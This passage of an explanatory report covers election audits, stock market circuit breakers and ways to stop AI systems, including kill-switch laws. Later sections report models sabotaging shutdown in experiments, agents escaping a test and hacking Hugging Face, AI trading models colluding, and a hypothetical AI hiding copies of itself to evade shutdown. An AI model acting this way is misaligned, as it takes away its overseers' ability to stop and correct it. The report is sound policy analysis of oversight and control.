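3. They roll dice in public to get a starting number. A published program turns it into a random list of ballots, so anyone can check the selection.
4. They find each ballot on the list, read it themselves and compare it with the system's reading.
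5. They stop if the sample is large enough, given any discrepancies. Otherwise they draw more ballots, if necessary until they have counted them all, and the full count replaces the reported result.

If the sample contains no discrepancies, it is large enough when it reaches

n = −2γ ln(α) / m

where α is the risk limit and m is the diluted margin, meaning the winner's lead in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. The constant γ is 1.03905. It makes the sample slightly larger so that a few small errors don't lead to a lot of extra counting. With a 5% risk limit and a 5% margin, n = 2 × 1.03905 × 2.996 / 0.05 = 124.5, so officials need 125 ballots.

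An example from Lindeman and Stark helps explain why so few are enough. In an election with 10,000 ballots, the reported winner has 4,000 votes and the runner-up 3,500, a diluted margin of 5%. A misread ballot can change the lead by at most two votes, by moving a vote from one candidate to the other. If the reported winner didn't really win, the system must have misread at least 250 ballots, or one in 40. The chance that 125 random draws miss all of them is 0.975 to the power of 125, or about 4%.

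The formula doesn't include the total number of ballots, so a sample of 125 would also be enough for ten million ballots with the same margin. The sample grows to 623 ballots at a margin of 1% and to 6,226 at 0.1%. It also grows when the audit finds discrepancies. At a 5% margin, finding a ballot that the system counted for the winner but that had no valid vote adds about 28 ballots. If the ballot was really for the runner-up, it adds about 140.

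Merced, California, used such an audit to check its November 2011 mayoral election. The voting system couldn't report how it had read each ballot, so the county scanned all 7,120 ballots, and a student used separate software to read the images. This second count gave the same winner, with a lead of 192 votes. Four people each chose two digits of the starting number used to select a random sample. Auditors then compared 198 ballots with the second count and found no discrepancies, which confirmed the winner at a 10% risk limit. Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017.

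If there is no record of how each ballot was read, officials can count the votes on randomly drawn ballots until the evidence for the winner is strong enough. This takes about 120 ballots on average if the winner has 60% of the vote, but 3,860 if the winner has 52%.

### What the audit can't detect

The audit compares the software's count with the paper ballots, so it can't detect that the ballots are wrong. If someone added 500 forged ballots before the audit, officials would count them like any others. Lindeman and Stark warn that without good evidence that the ballots are intact, the audit "might be mere theater". Keeping the ballots in a locked room, with a reliable record of who entered it, is therefore as important as the statistics.

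A ballot-printing machine might also print a different candidate from the one the voter chose on the screen, and the voter might put the ballot in the box without reading it. The audit would then confirm a vote the voter did not intend. Appel and Stark (2020) point out that marks made by hand necessarily reflect what the voter did, though a voter can still misunderstand the form.

The audit also does not cover people who never got to vote. Many polling stations look voters up in an electronic register. If the software wrongly turned away 300 people, the audit would have no ballots from them to sample. Rivest would want the register to create a paper record of each voter as well.

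With a 5% risk limit, an audit has up to a 5% chance of missing a wrong result. The chance is that high only when the system misread barely enough ballots to change the winner. If it misread one ballot in ten, the chance that 125 randomly drawn ballots would all match its readings is about two in a million.

### The right to a counter, a telephone and a letter

In early 2024, Brussels allowed all its public services to move online if they also kept a counter, a telephone service and contact by post. The law had two exceptions. An office could replace these channels with measures that gave at least an equivalent service, and it could skip any requirement that imposed a disproportionate burden. A group of charities and two trade unions asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to strike out the exceptions, arguing that they would let an office go fully digital. The governments replied that small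 offices needed some flexibility and that the law had never allowed them to drop every non-digital channel.

On 25 September 2025 the court rejected the challenge but limited both exceptions. The court's summary, *La Cour rejette le recours dirigé contre la législation bruxelloise* (Cour constitutionnelle, 2025), explains that any replacement must itself be non-digital, such as home visits or sessions in local offices, and must serve people at least as well. An office can't cite cost as a reason to offer neither the three channels nor an equivalent. The charities and unions still got most of the protection they wanted.

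Without such a right, the people who lose access are often those who depend most on public services. The Grondwettelijk Hof's judgment, *Arrest nr. 126/2025* (2025), records figures from Unia, Belgium's equal opportunities centre, which supported the challenge. According to Unia, half of Belgians aged 55 to 74 are digitally vulnerable, as are 70% of people with few qualifications and 60% of people with a health problem. The term covers people with weak digital skills as well as those who never go online, so many of them could manage a simple form with help, but a benefits claim with a deadline and several documents to upload is much harder.

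Belgium's federal government plans a weaker guarantee, with all its administrative procedures online by 2030 and at least one free non-digital channel, according to The Brussels Times' *Citizens must also be able to physically contact government, says Minister*. One channel may not be enough, because most deaf people can't use a telephone line and people who can't travel would struggle to use a distant counter. An office could also keep its telephone line but have an AI system answer the calls instead of a person.

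A right to use a counter also doesn't guarantee service in an outage. If the clerk types each application into the same system that the website uses, a fault in that system stops both the counter and the website from processing applications. The clerk can still take applications on paper, as staff in Irish hospitals did with patients' notes, but the applicant may have to wait for a decision until the computers are working again.

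### Checking a result and replacing a service

Paper can reveal that a digital system is wrong, or it can let people manage without the system. These are different jobs, and a record that is good for one may be useless for the other:

| | Can it reveal a digital error? | Can it keep the service going? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-marked ballot | Yes, by comparing a sample | Yes, by counting every ballot |
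| Printed bank statement | Yes, if the bank's records later disagree | No, a shop won't take it as payment |
| Banknote | No, it isn't linked to any account | Yes, while notes and change last |
| Paper form at a counter | Yes, if the office keeps it | Only if someone can decide the case without the computer |

Checking an AI system's decisions takes far fewer people than replacing the system. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to decide 20,000 claims a year, and a caseworker can decide four a day by hand. Checking a random sample of 125 claims a year would take one caseworker about 31 working days. If the AI fails, the office immediately needs 20 caseworkers to decide the usual 80 claims a day. A law that requires the office to keep paper files makes the checks possible, but it doesn't ensure that the office has 20 caseworkers available.

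The check is also less reassuring for benefits than for an election. If all 125 sampled decisions are correct, the office can be 95% confident that the AI gets fewer than about 2.4% of claims wrong. An error rate that low couldn't have changed the winner of the earlier election, but it could still leave more than 470 benefits claimants with the wrong decision. Each of them would need a way to have their own case reviewed.

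## What trading halts show about circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is meant to interrupt harm while it is happening, whereas auditing a sample of decisions finds errors only after they have done harm. Stock markets have the longest public record of how well circuit breakers work. Computers do most of the trading, exchanges record the time of every trade, and American exchanges have had automatic halts since 1988. Short pauses seem to help when buyers have briefly disappeared, but a badly designed halt can make people sell faster.

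### How American markets stop trading

The broadest American halts stop all share trading when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls far enough below its previous day's close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | The market closes for the day |

The first two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m., and each can happen only once a day, according to the SEC, the American stock market regulator. After a 7% halt, trading therefore can't halt again until the market is down 13%.

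Individual shares have had their own price limits since the SEC approved a "limit up-limit down" system in May 2012. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* explains that shares in large companies can't trade more than 5% away from their recent price, and most others no more than 10%. If a large company's shares have averaged $40 over the past five minutes, nobody can trade them below $38 or above $42. If the price stays stuck at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

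Trading firms must also be able to stop their own orders. Since 2011, American brokers with direct access to an exchange have needed automatic controls that block orders above preset financial limits. European rules have gone further since 2018, requiring firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that cancels all their outstanding orders at once.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

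American share prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 and was then worth about $50,000. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, studied confidential records of every E-mini trade that day. Their paper also quotes the official report by staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, which gives this sequence:

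1. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.
2. Fast automated traders and others bought the contracts at first, but the price soon fell rapidly.
3. By 2:45:28 the E-mini had lost 5.1%, and the orders to buy it had shrunk to less than 1% of their level early that day.
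4. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds.
5. The price steadied when trading resumed, then rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.
6. Many single shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.
7. By 3:08 most prices had returned to normal.

The program's volume target created a feedback loop. Suppose 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, so the program sold 900 in the next. If fast traders passed those 900 among themselves ten times, they would add 9,000 to the volume without any lasting buyer, and the program would respond by selling 810 more. Within the previous year, the same company had sold a similar number of contracts using methods that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 took more than five hours that time,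 compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, the fastest automated traders, made the crash worse but didn't cause it. The 16 accounts they put in this group rarely held more than 4,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb the sale. These traders also tended to take the last contracts available at each price, which made the price move faster. Other researchers can't check this analysis because the data are confidential. American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing such orders, but how much his orders contributed to the crash remains disputed.

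The five-second pause probably helped. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the selling program kept running until 2:51, after the price had begun to rise. The market therefore recovered without anyone stopping the seller, which suggests that the main problem was a temporary lack of buyers. One recovery isn't enough to show that the pause brought buyers back, since the low prices might have attracted them anyway.

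Other safeguards may have made the crash worse. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares when their prices moved sharply, but other exchanges didn't. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that the regulators suspected this difference worsened the disruption. Benzinga's *SEC Report* notes that many trading firms also had their own automatic pauses. These pauses protected individual firms, but when many firms paused at once, the market lost the buyers it needed.

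The market-wide circuit breaker did not trip. It was then based on the Dow Jones index, which fell 9.2%, just short of the 10% threshold, according to the stock exchange IEX. Regulators later lowered the threshold to 7% and switched to the S&P 500.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes without a stop

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software update. A technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent out orders. The eighth still had an old program that didn't register when orders had been filled, so it kept sending them. When the market opened, Knight began buying and selling shares it didn't want.

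Before the opening, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. Staff later tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which activated the old program there too. The trading lasted about 45 minutes and left Knight with positions worth more than $6 billion. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected these trades, but had not connected it to an automatic block. At the average rate the positions grew, a block would have acted within about a second.

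A market-wide halt did not help because Knight was buying some shares and selling others, which barely moved the index. Knight needed a halt triggered by its own trading. A rival agreed to take over Knight within months, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls.

### China's breaker lasts four days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the main index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds that afternoon. On 7 January it reached both again within half an hour of the opening, after less than 15 minutes of actual trading. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

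*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to increased volatility. The market also fell because China's currency was weakening and investors expected large shareholders to sell when a temporary ban on their sales ended. The main index fell roughly another 10% by the end of the month, even with the breaker no longer in use.

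The gap between the thresholds was clearly too small, at two percentage points compared with six in the American system. After the first halt, a further two-point fall would close the market until the next day, so anyone who needed cash had a good reason to sell at once.

### The magnet effect

Traders who rush to sell before a halt can push prices towards the threshold, which economists call the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model to compare the same market with and without a breaker. The effect arises like this:

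1. During a halt, investors can't sell, even if bad news arrives.
2. As a halt becomes more likely, they therefore become less willing to hold shares.
3. The price has to fall further to attract buyers.
4. That fall brings the threshold closer, which makes a halt still more likely.

This chain of events can happen without anyone panicking. A fund that must repay a loan by the afternoon might sensibly sell when the market is down 6%, even if it thinks shares are cheap, because it can't risk being unable to sell later if trading halts.

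The researchers then examined E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020, measuring how far the market was from the next halt. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that as the market got closer to a halt, prices swung more, further falls became more likely and trading increased. These findings fit the model but don't prove that the breaker caused the changes. Markets usually become more volatile when they fall, and the S&P 500 came close to a 7% fall on only a few days in those years.

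Other research on the magnet effect is divided. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) cites evidence of the effect in Korean shares, but also a study of American bond futures in which prices tended to turn back before reaching the limit. Brugler and Linton (2014) found in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* that suspending a share might not improve trading in that share, but helped stop poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares in a falling market.

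Hui Chen, one of the model's authors, recommends choosing a threshold to suit a market's normal volatility. The table shows why, assuming that prices move randomly through the day:

| Standard deviation of daily price changes | Threshold | How often a halt occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | Practically never |
| 2.5% | 5% | One trading day in 22 |
| 2.5% | 10% | One trading day in about 16,000 |
| 4% | 7% | One trading day in 12 |

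Real markets have more extreme days than this, so every figure is too optimistic, but the comparison still holds. In a volatile market, a 5% threshold regularly interrupts ordinary trading. The last row shows that a threshold that suits calm conditions can trip often in a crisis.

Thresholds can also become unsuitable as a market grows. Before 1998, American stock trading stopped when the Dow fell by 350 points, and again at 550. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading* reports concern that this halted trading too soon and might spark panic selling. With the Dow at about 9,000, a 350-point fall was less than 4%. Regulators therefore replaced the point thresholds with percentages.

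Chen also wants halts to depend on more direct signs of disorder than the price. In another model, from *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt triggered by high volatility causes a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by a price level.

### August 2015: halts in some shares but not others

On 24 August 2015, the single-share limits caused 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share, were affected most. One of the largest funds tracking the S&P 500 briefly fell 26%, although the index never fell much more than 5%.

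Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. If the shares are worth $100 and the fund costs $98, they buy the fund, sell the shares and keep the difference. They can't do this safely when trading in some of the shares has stopped, because they can't sell those shares or be sure what they are worth. Many traders therefore stopped buying the funds. The funds' prices then fell far enough to trigger trading pauses in the funds too, which made it even harder to work out the right prices.

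Each pause followed its rule, but the rules treated a fund and the shares it held as separate products. Exchanges have since changed how halted shares and funds reopen.

### March 2020: did the market need to stop?

As COVID-19 spread, the American market's 7% circuit breaker tripped on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. The market closed 12% down on 16 March but never reached the 13% threshold for a second halt, so it avoided the immediate second closure that had occurred in China.

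In the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the exchanges concluded that the breaker had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. But the exchanges were judging their own rules, and Chen is less convinced. Chen saw no obvious sign that trading was breaking down before the halts, and thinks the market would probably have been fine without them. The pandemic was a good reason for prices to fall, and a halt couldn't change that.

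The halts also revealed delays in exchanges' responses to the stop signal. According to an SEC filing, the exchanges later proposed rules that would require them to join industry-wide tests of the breaker and to analyse any future halt within six months.

### Do the halts suit AI trading agents?

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that firms relying on similar AI models might all sell at once in a crisis. A model might also learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it, or collude with other models without its managers noticing.

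These dangers are mostly still in the future. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI yet (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). A survey published a year later found that 46% of responding financial firms used AI agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). The survey covered all uses of agents, so it doesn't show how many of the agents trade.

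In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor, asked whether markets need stronger safeguards, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, in case faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She thinks requiring a human in the loop for every agent's action is "unlikely to be realistic". The Bank is using simulated markets to learn which features of AI agents make them herd. In its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), the Bank was by November calling for strict access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing, but it hadn't decided whether existing halts were enough.

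Existing trading halts respond to prices, so they work even if nobody understands why the agents are selling. But a 15-minute pause was designed to give people time to think. If a thousand agents run on the same model, they may all reach the same conclusion during the pause and resume selling afterwards. The pause would still give their owners time to switch them off, if the owners knew which agents were at fault.

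AI could also strengthen the magnet effect. An agent that had learned how other traders behave near a threshold might sell early and buy back more cheaply after the halt, or deliberately push the price towards the threshold. Collusion that kept prices artificially steady would not trip a breaker.

Stock market halts also don't cover bank deposits. The Bank of England worries that AI agents could move customers' savings between banks much faster than people do. Pausing withdrawals might save a bank, but it would also stop customers from paying their rent, and news of a pause at one bank could prompt withdrawals from others.

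### Pausing a market and pausing a water plant

The river plant's limit on chlorine dose, like a market's threshold for halting trading, has to leave room for normal swings. Otherwise an ordinary storm would trip the breaker just when the town needed more chlorine. The stop should also be automatic, since staff may overlook a warning or make the fault worse, as Knight's staff did.

Neighbouring plants should coordinate their stops, as exchanges have learned to do. If three plants supply equal shares of water to the same pipes and one shuts down, the other two must each pump 50% more, which may trip their own breakers and leave everyone without water. Each plant's breaker might pass its own test and still contribute to a regional failure, so utilities need to test them together.

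The magnet effect carries over to other systems only where people or AI agents can anticipate the stop. A pump can't anticipate a breaker tripping, so it won't run faster beforehand. But if a utility announced that it would cut off the supply when the water tower was 20% full, households might fill their baths at 30% and drain the tower to 20% sooner.

The biggest difference between stock markets and services such as water supply and hospitals is that stopping a market does less harm. A 15-minute halt takes up less than 4% of an American trading day, and most investors can wait. Exchanges can also undo some of the damage, as they did in 2010 by cancelling the trades made at the most extreme prices. A waterworks can't recall contaminated water that people have drunk, and a hospital can't suspend intensive care while its staff investigate a fault.

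Other services can sometimes make pausing less disruptive. A water plant with no storage, for example, could build a tower like Braham's. Pausing an AI agent that writes software often causes little disruption, because the agent can finish the work later.

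## How an AI system can be stopped, and who can stop it

A stock exchange can pause trading because it runs the computers that match buyers with sellers. No one has the same control over an AI agent, which combines a model, a program that acts on the model's output, and the accounts and machines that both use. Different companies may control these parts, and stopping one part can leave the others running.

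### Six places to stop a purchasing agent

Suppose the utility that owns the river plant uses an AI agent to buy supplies. The plant uses about 16 kilograms of chlorine a day, so it needs a one-tonne delivery roughly every two months. One Monday the agent misreads a stock report. It orders a tonne at 9 a.m. and another every ten minutes, each from a different supplier. A manager notices at 9.55. By then the agent has placed six orders, more than a year's supply of a dangerous chemical, and a seventh is waiting in the ordering system.

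The model only produces text, such as "order one tonne from supplier G", and the program, which is ordinary software, turns that text into an order. The model and the program usually run on different companies' servers. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt an agent. The table shows what these are for the chlorine orders.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt stops | What carries on |
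|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The model's provider | New instructions to this agent | The seventh order, which the model has already issued |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The utility | Orders through the ordering system | The program, which may try another route, such as emailing a supplier |
| The program's server | The utility or its cloud company | The program | The model, which could serve a new copy of the program elsewhere |
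| The model's servers | The model's provider | Answers to everyone who uses those servers | The program, with the seventh order still waiting |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Any model running on those chips, if the chips have such a control | Anything running on other chips |
| The power supply | The power company or data centre | Every machine it feeds | Machines elsewhere |

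None of these halts cancels the six orders already placed. Perez calls such completed actions "the blind spot of stop". To deal with them as well, the manager might proceed like this:

1. Revoke the agent's access to the ordering system, its email account and the company card.
2. Cancel the seventh order.
3. Copy the agent's log, which lists what it ordered and from whom.
4. Shut down the program, along with anything that would restart it.
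5. Ring the six suppliers. Four cancel, but two lorries have already left, so the plant has to store two extra tonnes safely or pay to send them back.

If the manager had cut the power first, they might have lost the log, and with it the list of suppliers to call. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that sets out the order of steps for stopping a system.

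The processors have the least developed controls of the six places where an AI system can be stopped. Export controls restrict who can buy advanced chips, but not what the buyer runs on them. Some researchers propose chips that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renews their licence. A regulator could then stop an AI company by letting its chips' licences expire. But the licensing system would also create a risk of common-cause failure, because a fault in it could stop every such chip at once, including those in hospitals.

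A stop command also needs proof of who sent it, because an agent that obeys anyone who plausibly claims authority is easy to hijack. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's.

When several companies must act together to stop a system, they may have no duty to help one another. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage web addresses worked together against the Conficker worm, which began spreading in November 2008. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because members would have quit.

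### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez's study of AI incidents, mentioned earlier, drew on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The two language models that classified the incidents, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately read the reports on 1,400 of them and answered the same questions about each:

- Was AI central to the harm? Perez dropped 187 incidents where it wasn't, leaving 1,213.
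- What stopped the system, if anything did?
- If nothing did, could someone have stopped it? If not, did they lack the legal authority or the technical means?

Perez resolved the models' disagreements using rules fixed beforehand, and decided some of the harder cases personally.

In 972 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. In most of the other 241, an institution stepped in:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Example |
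|---|---|---|
| The company or another private organisation | 76 | Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after racist posts |
| A government agency | 58 | American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX |
| A court | 41 | A Brazilian court halted face recognition in São Paulo's metro |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | |

The technical cut-off, the closest thing to the popular idea of a kill switch, was the rarest. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. In the remaining 632, somebody could in principle have stopped the system but lacked either the authority or the means:

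| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 |
| Societal, such as biased risk scores | 129 | 14 |
| Economic, such as fraud | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

The technical means were missing in 30 of the 35 cases where the system was an AI agent. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the study provides little evidence about agents like the one buying chlorine.

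The 80% figure doesn't measure how often off-switches fail. Perez didn't count a withdrawal after the harm was complete as a stop. When a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry in 2016 and killed its driver, for example, the harm was over before anyone else could intervene. A database of harms also misses most cases in which someone stopped a system in time.

The finding that legal authority was usually missing depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told the models to treat deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, although no technology can reliably screen out such content beforehand. In 78 cases the rule settled a disagreement between the models, and counting those as technical gaps would cut the legal share from 80% to 68%. But both models cited the rule in their reasons for 249 of the 506 legal cases, and counting all of those as technical gaps would cut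 the share to 41%. The pattern for physical harms doesn't depend on this rule.

Language models also make errors. Claude and Codex agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases, but they would have agreed in about 63% by chance because most incidents had no stop. They agreed on whether a stop was possible in only 60% of cases. Perez also checked 24 cases on which the models agreed, mostly harder ones, and changed their shared answer in five, so the two models sometimes made the same mistake.

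### Accidents and AI that resists

The purchasing agent made a mistake, but it didn't resist being stopped. Perez also cites experiments in which some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Because a model can act only through a program, revoking a password works against an agent that resists as well as one that makes a mistake, provided that the agent can't restore its own access.

Gruetzemacher would handle accidents and resistance differently. In an accident, AI systems interact too fast or depend on each other too closely, and separating them ends the trouble. The water plants that all kept moving their pumping to the same cheap hour are a small example. An automatic circuit breaker could cut them off from the hourly price, let engineers investigate, and reconnect them the same day.

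An AI acting against its operators may adapt to each countermeasure. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes graduated measures that people order deliberately and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The framework matches both kinds of response to three classes of severity:

| Class | Circuit breakers for accidents | Graduated measures against a resisting AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no major restriction of infrastructure | Automatic kill switches and limits on the speed of decisions | Closer monitoring and isolation of the system |
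| 1: serious restriction | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and splitting of national networks | Cutting networks and access to computing power |
| 2: widespread shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and factories |

A Class 2 shutdown could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable at that level, because a false alarm would itself cause a catastrophe. Cutting only the data networks would leave the electricity on, but Gruetzemacher warns that an interruption lasting days could break the supply chains that rely on those networks.

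The harm also depends on how long the shutdown lasts. An AI that resists might hide copies of itself on ordinary people's devices and restart when the networks return. Suppose cutting a country's networks costs $1 billion a day. If engineers contain the AI in two days but need another 28 to be sure that no copies remain, keeping the networks off for all 30 days costs $30 billion instead of $2 billion. Gruetzemacher suggests that leaders order a measure only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measure would cause. In this case they should compare the threat with the full $30 billion.

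The framework leaves out detection, so it offers no way to tell an accident from resistance. An agent that changes an alarm threshold may have misunderstood its task or be preparing to avoid detection. If operators mistake resistance for an accident, a quick reset gives the AI another chance to resist, but treating an accident as resistance may keep a vital service off for weeks unnecessarily.

Gruetzemacher also wants a circuit breaker to disconnect by default if someone tampers with it. That suits a data centre running AI but would be dangerous on a power grid. Attackers caused a blackout in Ukraine in 2015 by opening breakers, and breakers that opened when tampered with would have made the attack easier.

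### How Anthropic withdrew and restored two models

The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 is a rare public example of a government forcing a stop and the company then restarting in stages. Perez gives this sequence:

1. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Automatic filters diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted.
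2. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued its order barring foreign nationals, which covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone.
3. Anthropic trained a new filter to block a method of getting round the safeguards, which the government had given as its reason for the order.
4. The government eased its restrictions on Mythos 5 on about 26 June and allowed access again on 30 June. Anthropic relaunched Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

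The stop worked because Anthropic controlled access to both models and obeyed the order. It shut off access to the models but did not stop the programs that customers had built around them. If the chlorine-buying agent had used Fable 5, its program would have kept running, and the agent could have continued ordering if the utility had set it to switch to another company's model. Anthropic also could not have withdrawn a model that it had let people download, because they would have had their own copies.

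It is harder to judge whether the order was justified. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The order relied on export controls, which exist to keep technology from foreigners, so it was poorly suited to a model that might be dangerous no matter who used it.

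The restart was better designed. Anthropic fixed an identified fault, the government checked the fix, and access returned gradually. Perez finds that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect the restart stage.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Few governments have a legal power designed to stop AI. Only seven of the forty instruments in Perez's survey contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only three apply to a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese one. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts this would work in an emergency because the law doesn't specify which agency should act.

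The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) proposes a more detailed power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9917. A draft dated 13 July would cover companies that offer an AI system to others through an online service, if the system took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually.

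Covered companies would have to be able to stop their model producing output, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger, after determining that one of the following had occurred outside a structured test:

- The AI sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
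- It behaved in a way its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The company would have to save the model and its activity records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would then verify this, for example by inspecting the site. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also apply to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

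Violating the emergency provisions could bring fines of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A $20 million fine is about 15 days' revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but less than four hours' revenue for one with $50 billion, so the largest companies might treat it as a cost of doing business. The government could also ask a court to enforce the law.

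*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Congressman Ted Lieu's office, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the June withdrawal and to a July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The draft fits neither case well. In June the government objected to a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which doesn't match any of the four conditions. The July incident began in a test, and the draft excludes events during structured testing. Lawyers could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped, but Congress could easily make that explicit in the bill.

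The emergency power would also come late, since the Secretary could use it only after an incident. Under the draft, the Secretary would consider requiring that companies be able to take milder steps when there is a credible risk, such as slowing the system or moving its users to a backup. That would help a water utility that depended on the model, but the draft doesn't require that a backup exist. Perez adds that an order would have no time limit and no conditions for restarting the system.

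Supporters think a dependable stop would speed up AI adoption. Mark Beall, who runs an advocacy group called the AI Policy Network, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI down. People who support that ability can still disagree about who should decide to use it and on what evidence.

Congress hadn't passed the bill by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to approve the shutdown powers before newly elected members take their seats in January. If the bill doesn't pass by then, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

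### A British power to close data centres

In the UK Parliament, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed letting the government make regulations that allow a minister to shut down a data centre, or only the AI systems in it. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* has support from Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs and an independent. The regulations could apply to the servers, processors and power supply, which no law in Perez's survey covers.

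The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had caused or contributed to a failure or security breach in important computer systems, and that this posed a risk of catastrophe, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life. The minister could therefore act before the worst harm occurred, which the American bill might not allow. The minister would have to report the order and the reasons for it to Parliament within seven days.

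Data centre operators would have to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular exercises. Before reopening, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. Failing to meet such requirements would be a criminal offence, and the regulations could let officials close premises or turn off systems themselves. An operator could challenge such action in the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or order compensation. The exercises and reopening conditions are advantages over the American draft.

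Closing a whole data centre would also cut off customers who had nothing to do with the emergency. Suppose an AI system uses 5% of the machines in a building that also holds a hospital's patient records. Shutting down only the AI would keep the records online, but if the AI had spread to the other machines, the minister might have to choose between leaving it running and taking the records offline. Regular exercises could at least show beforehand which customers needed a backup.

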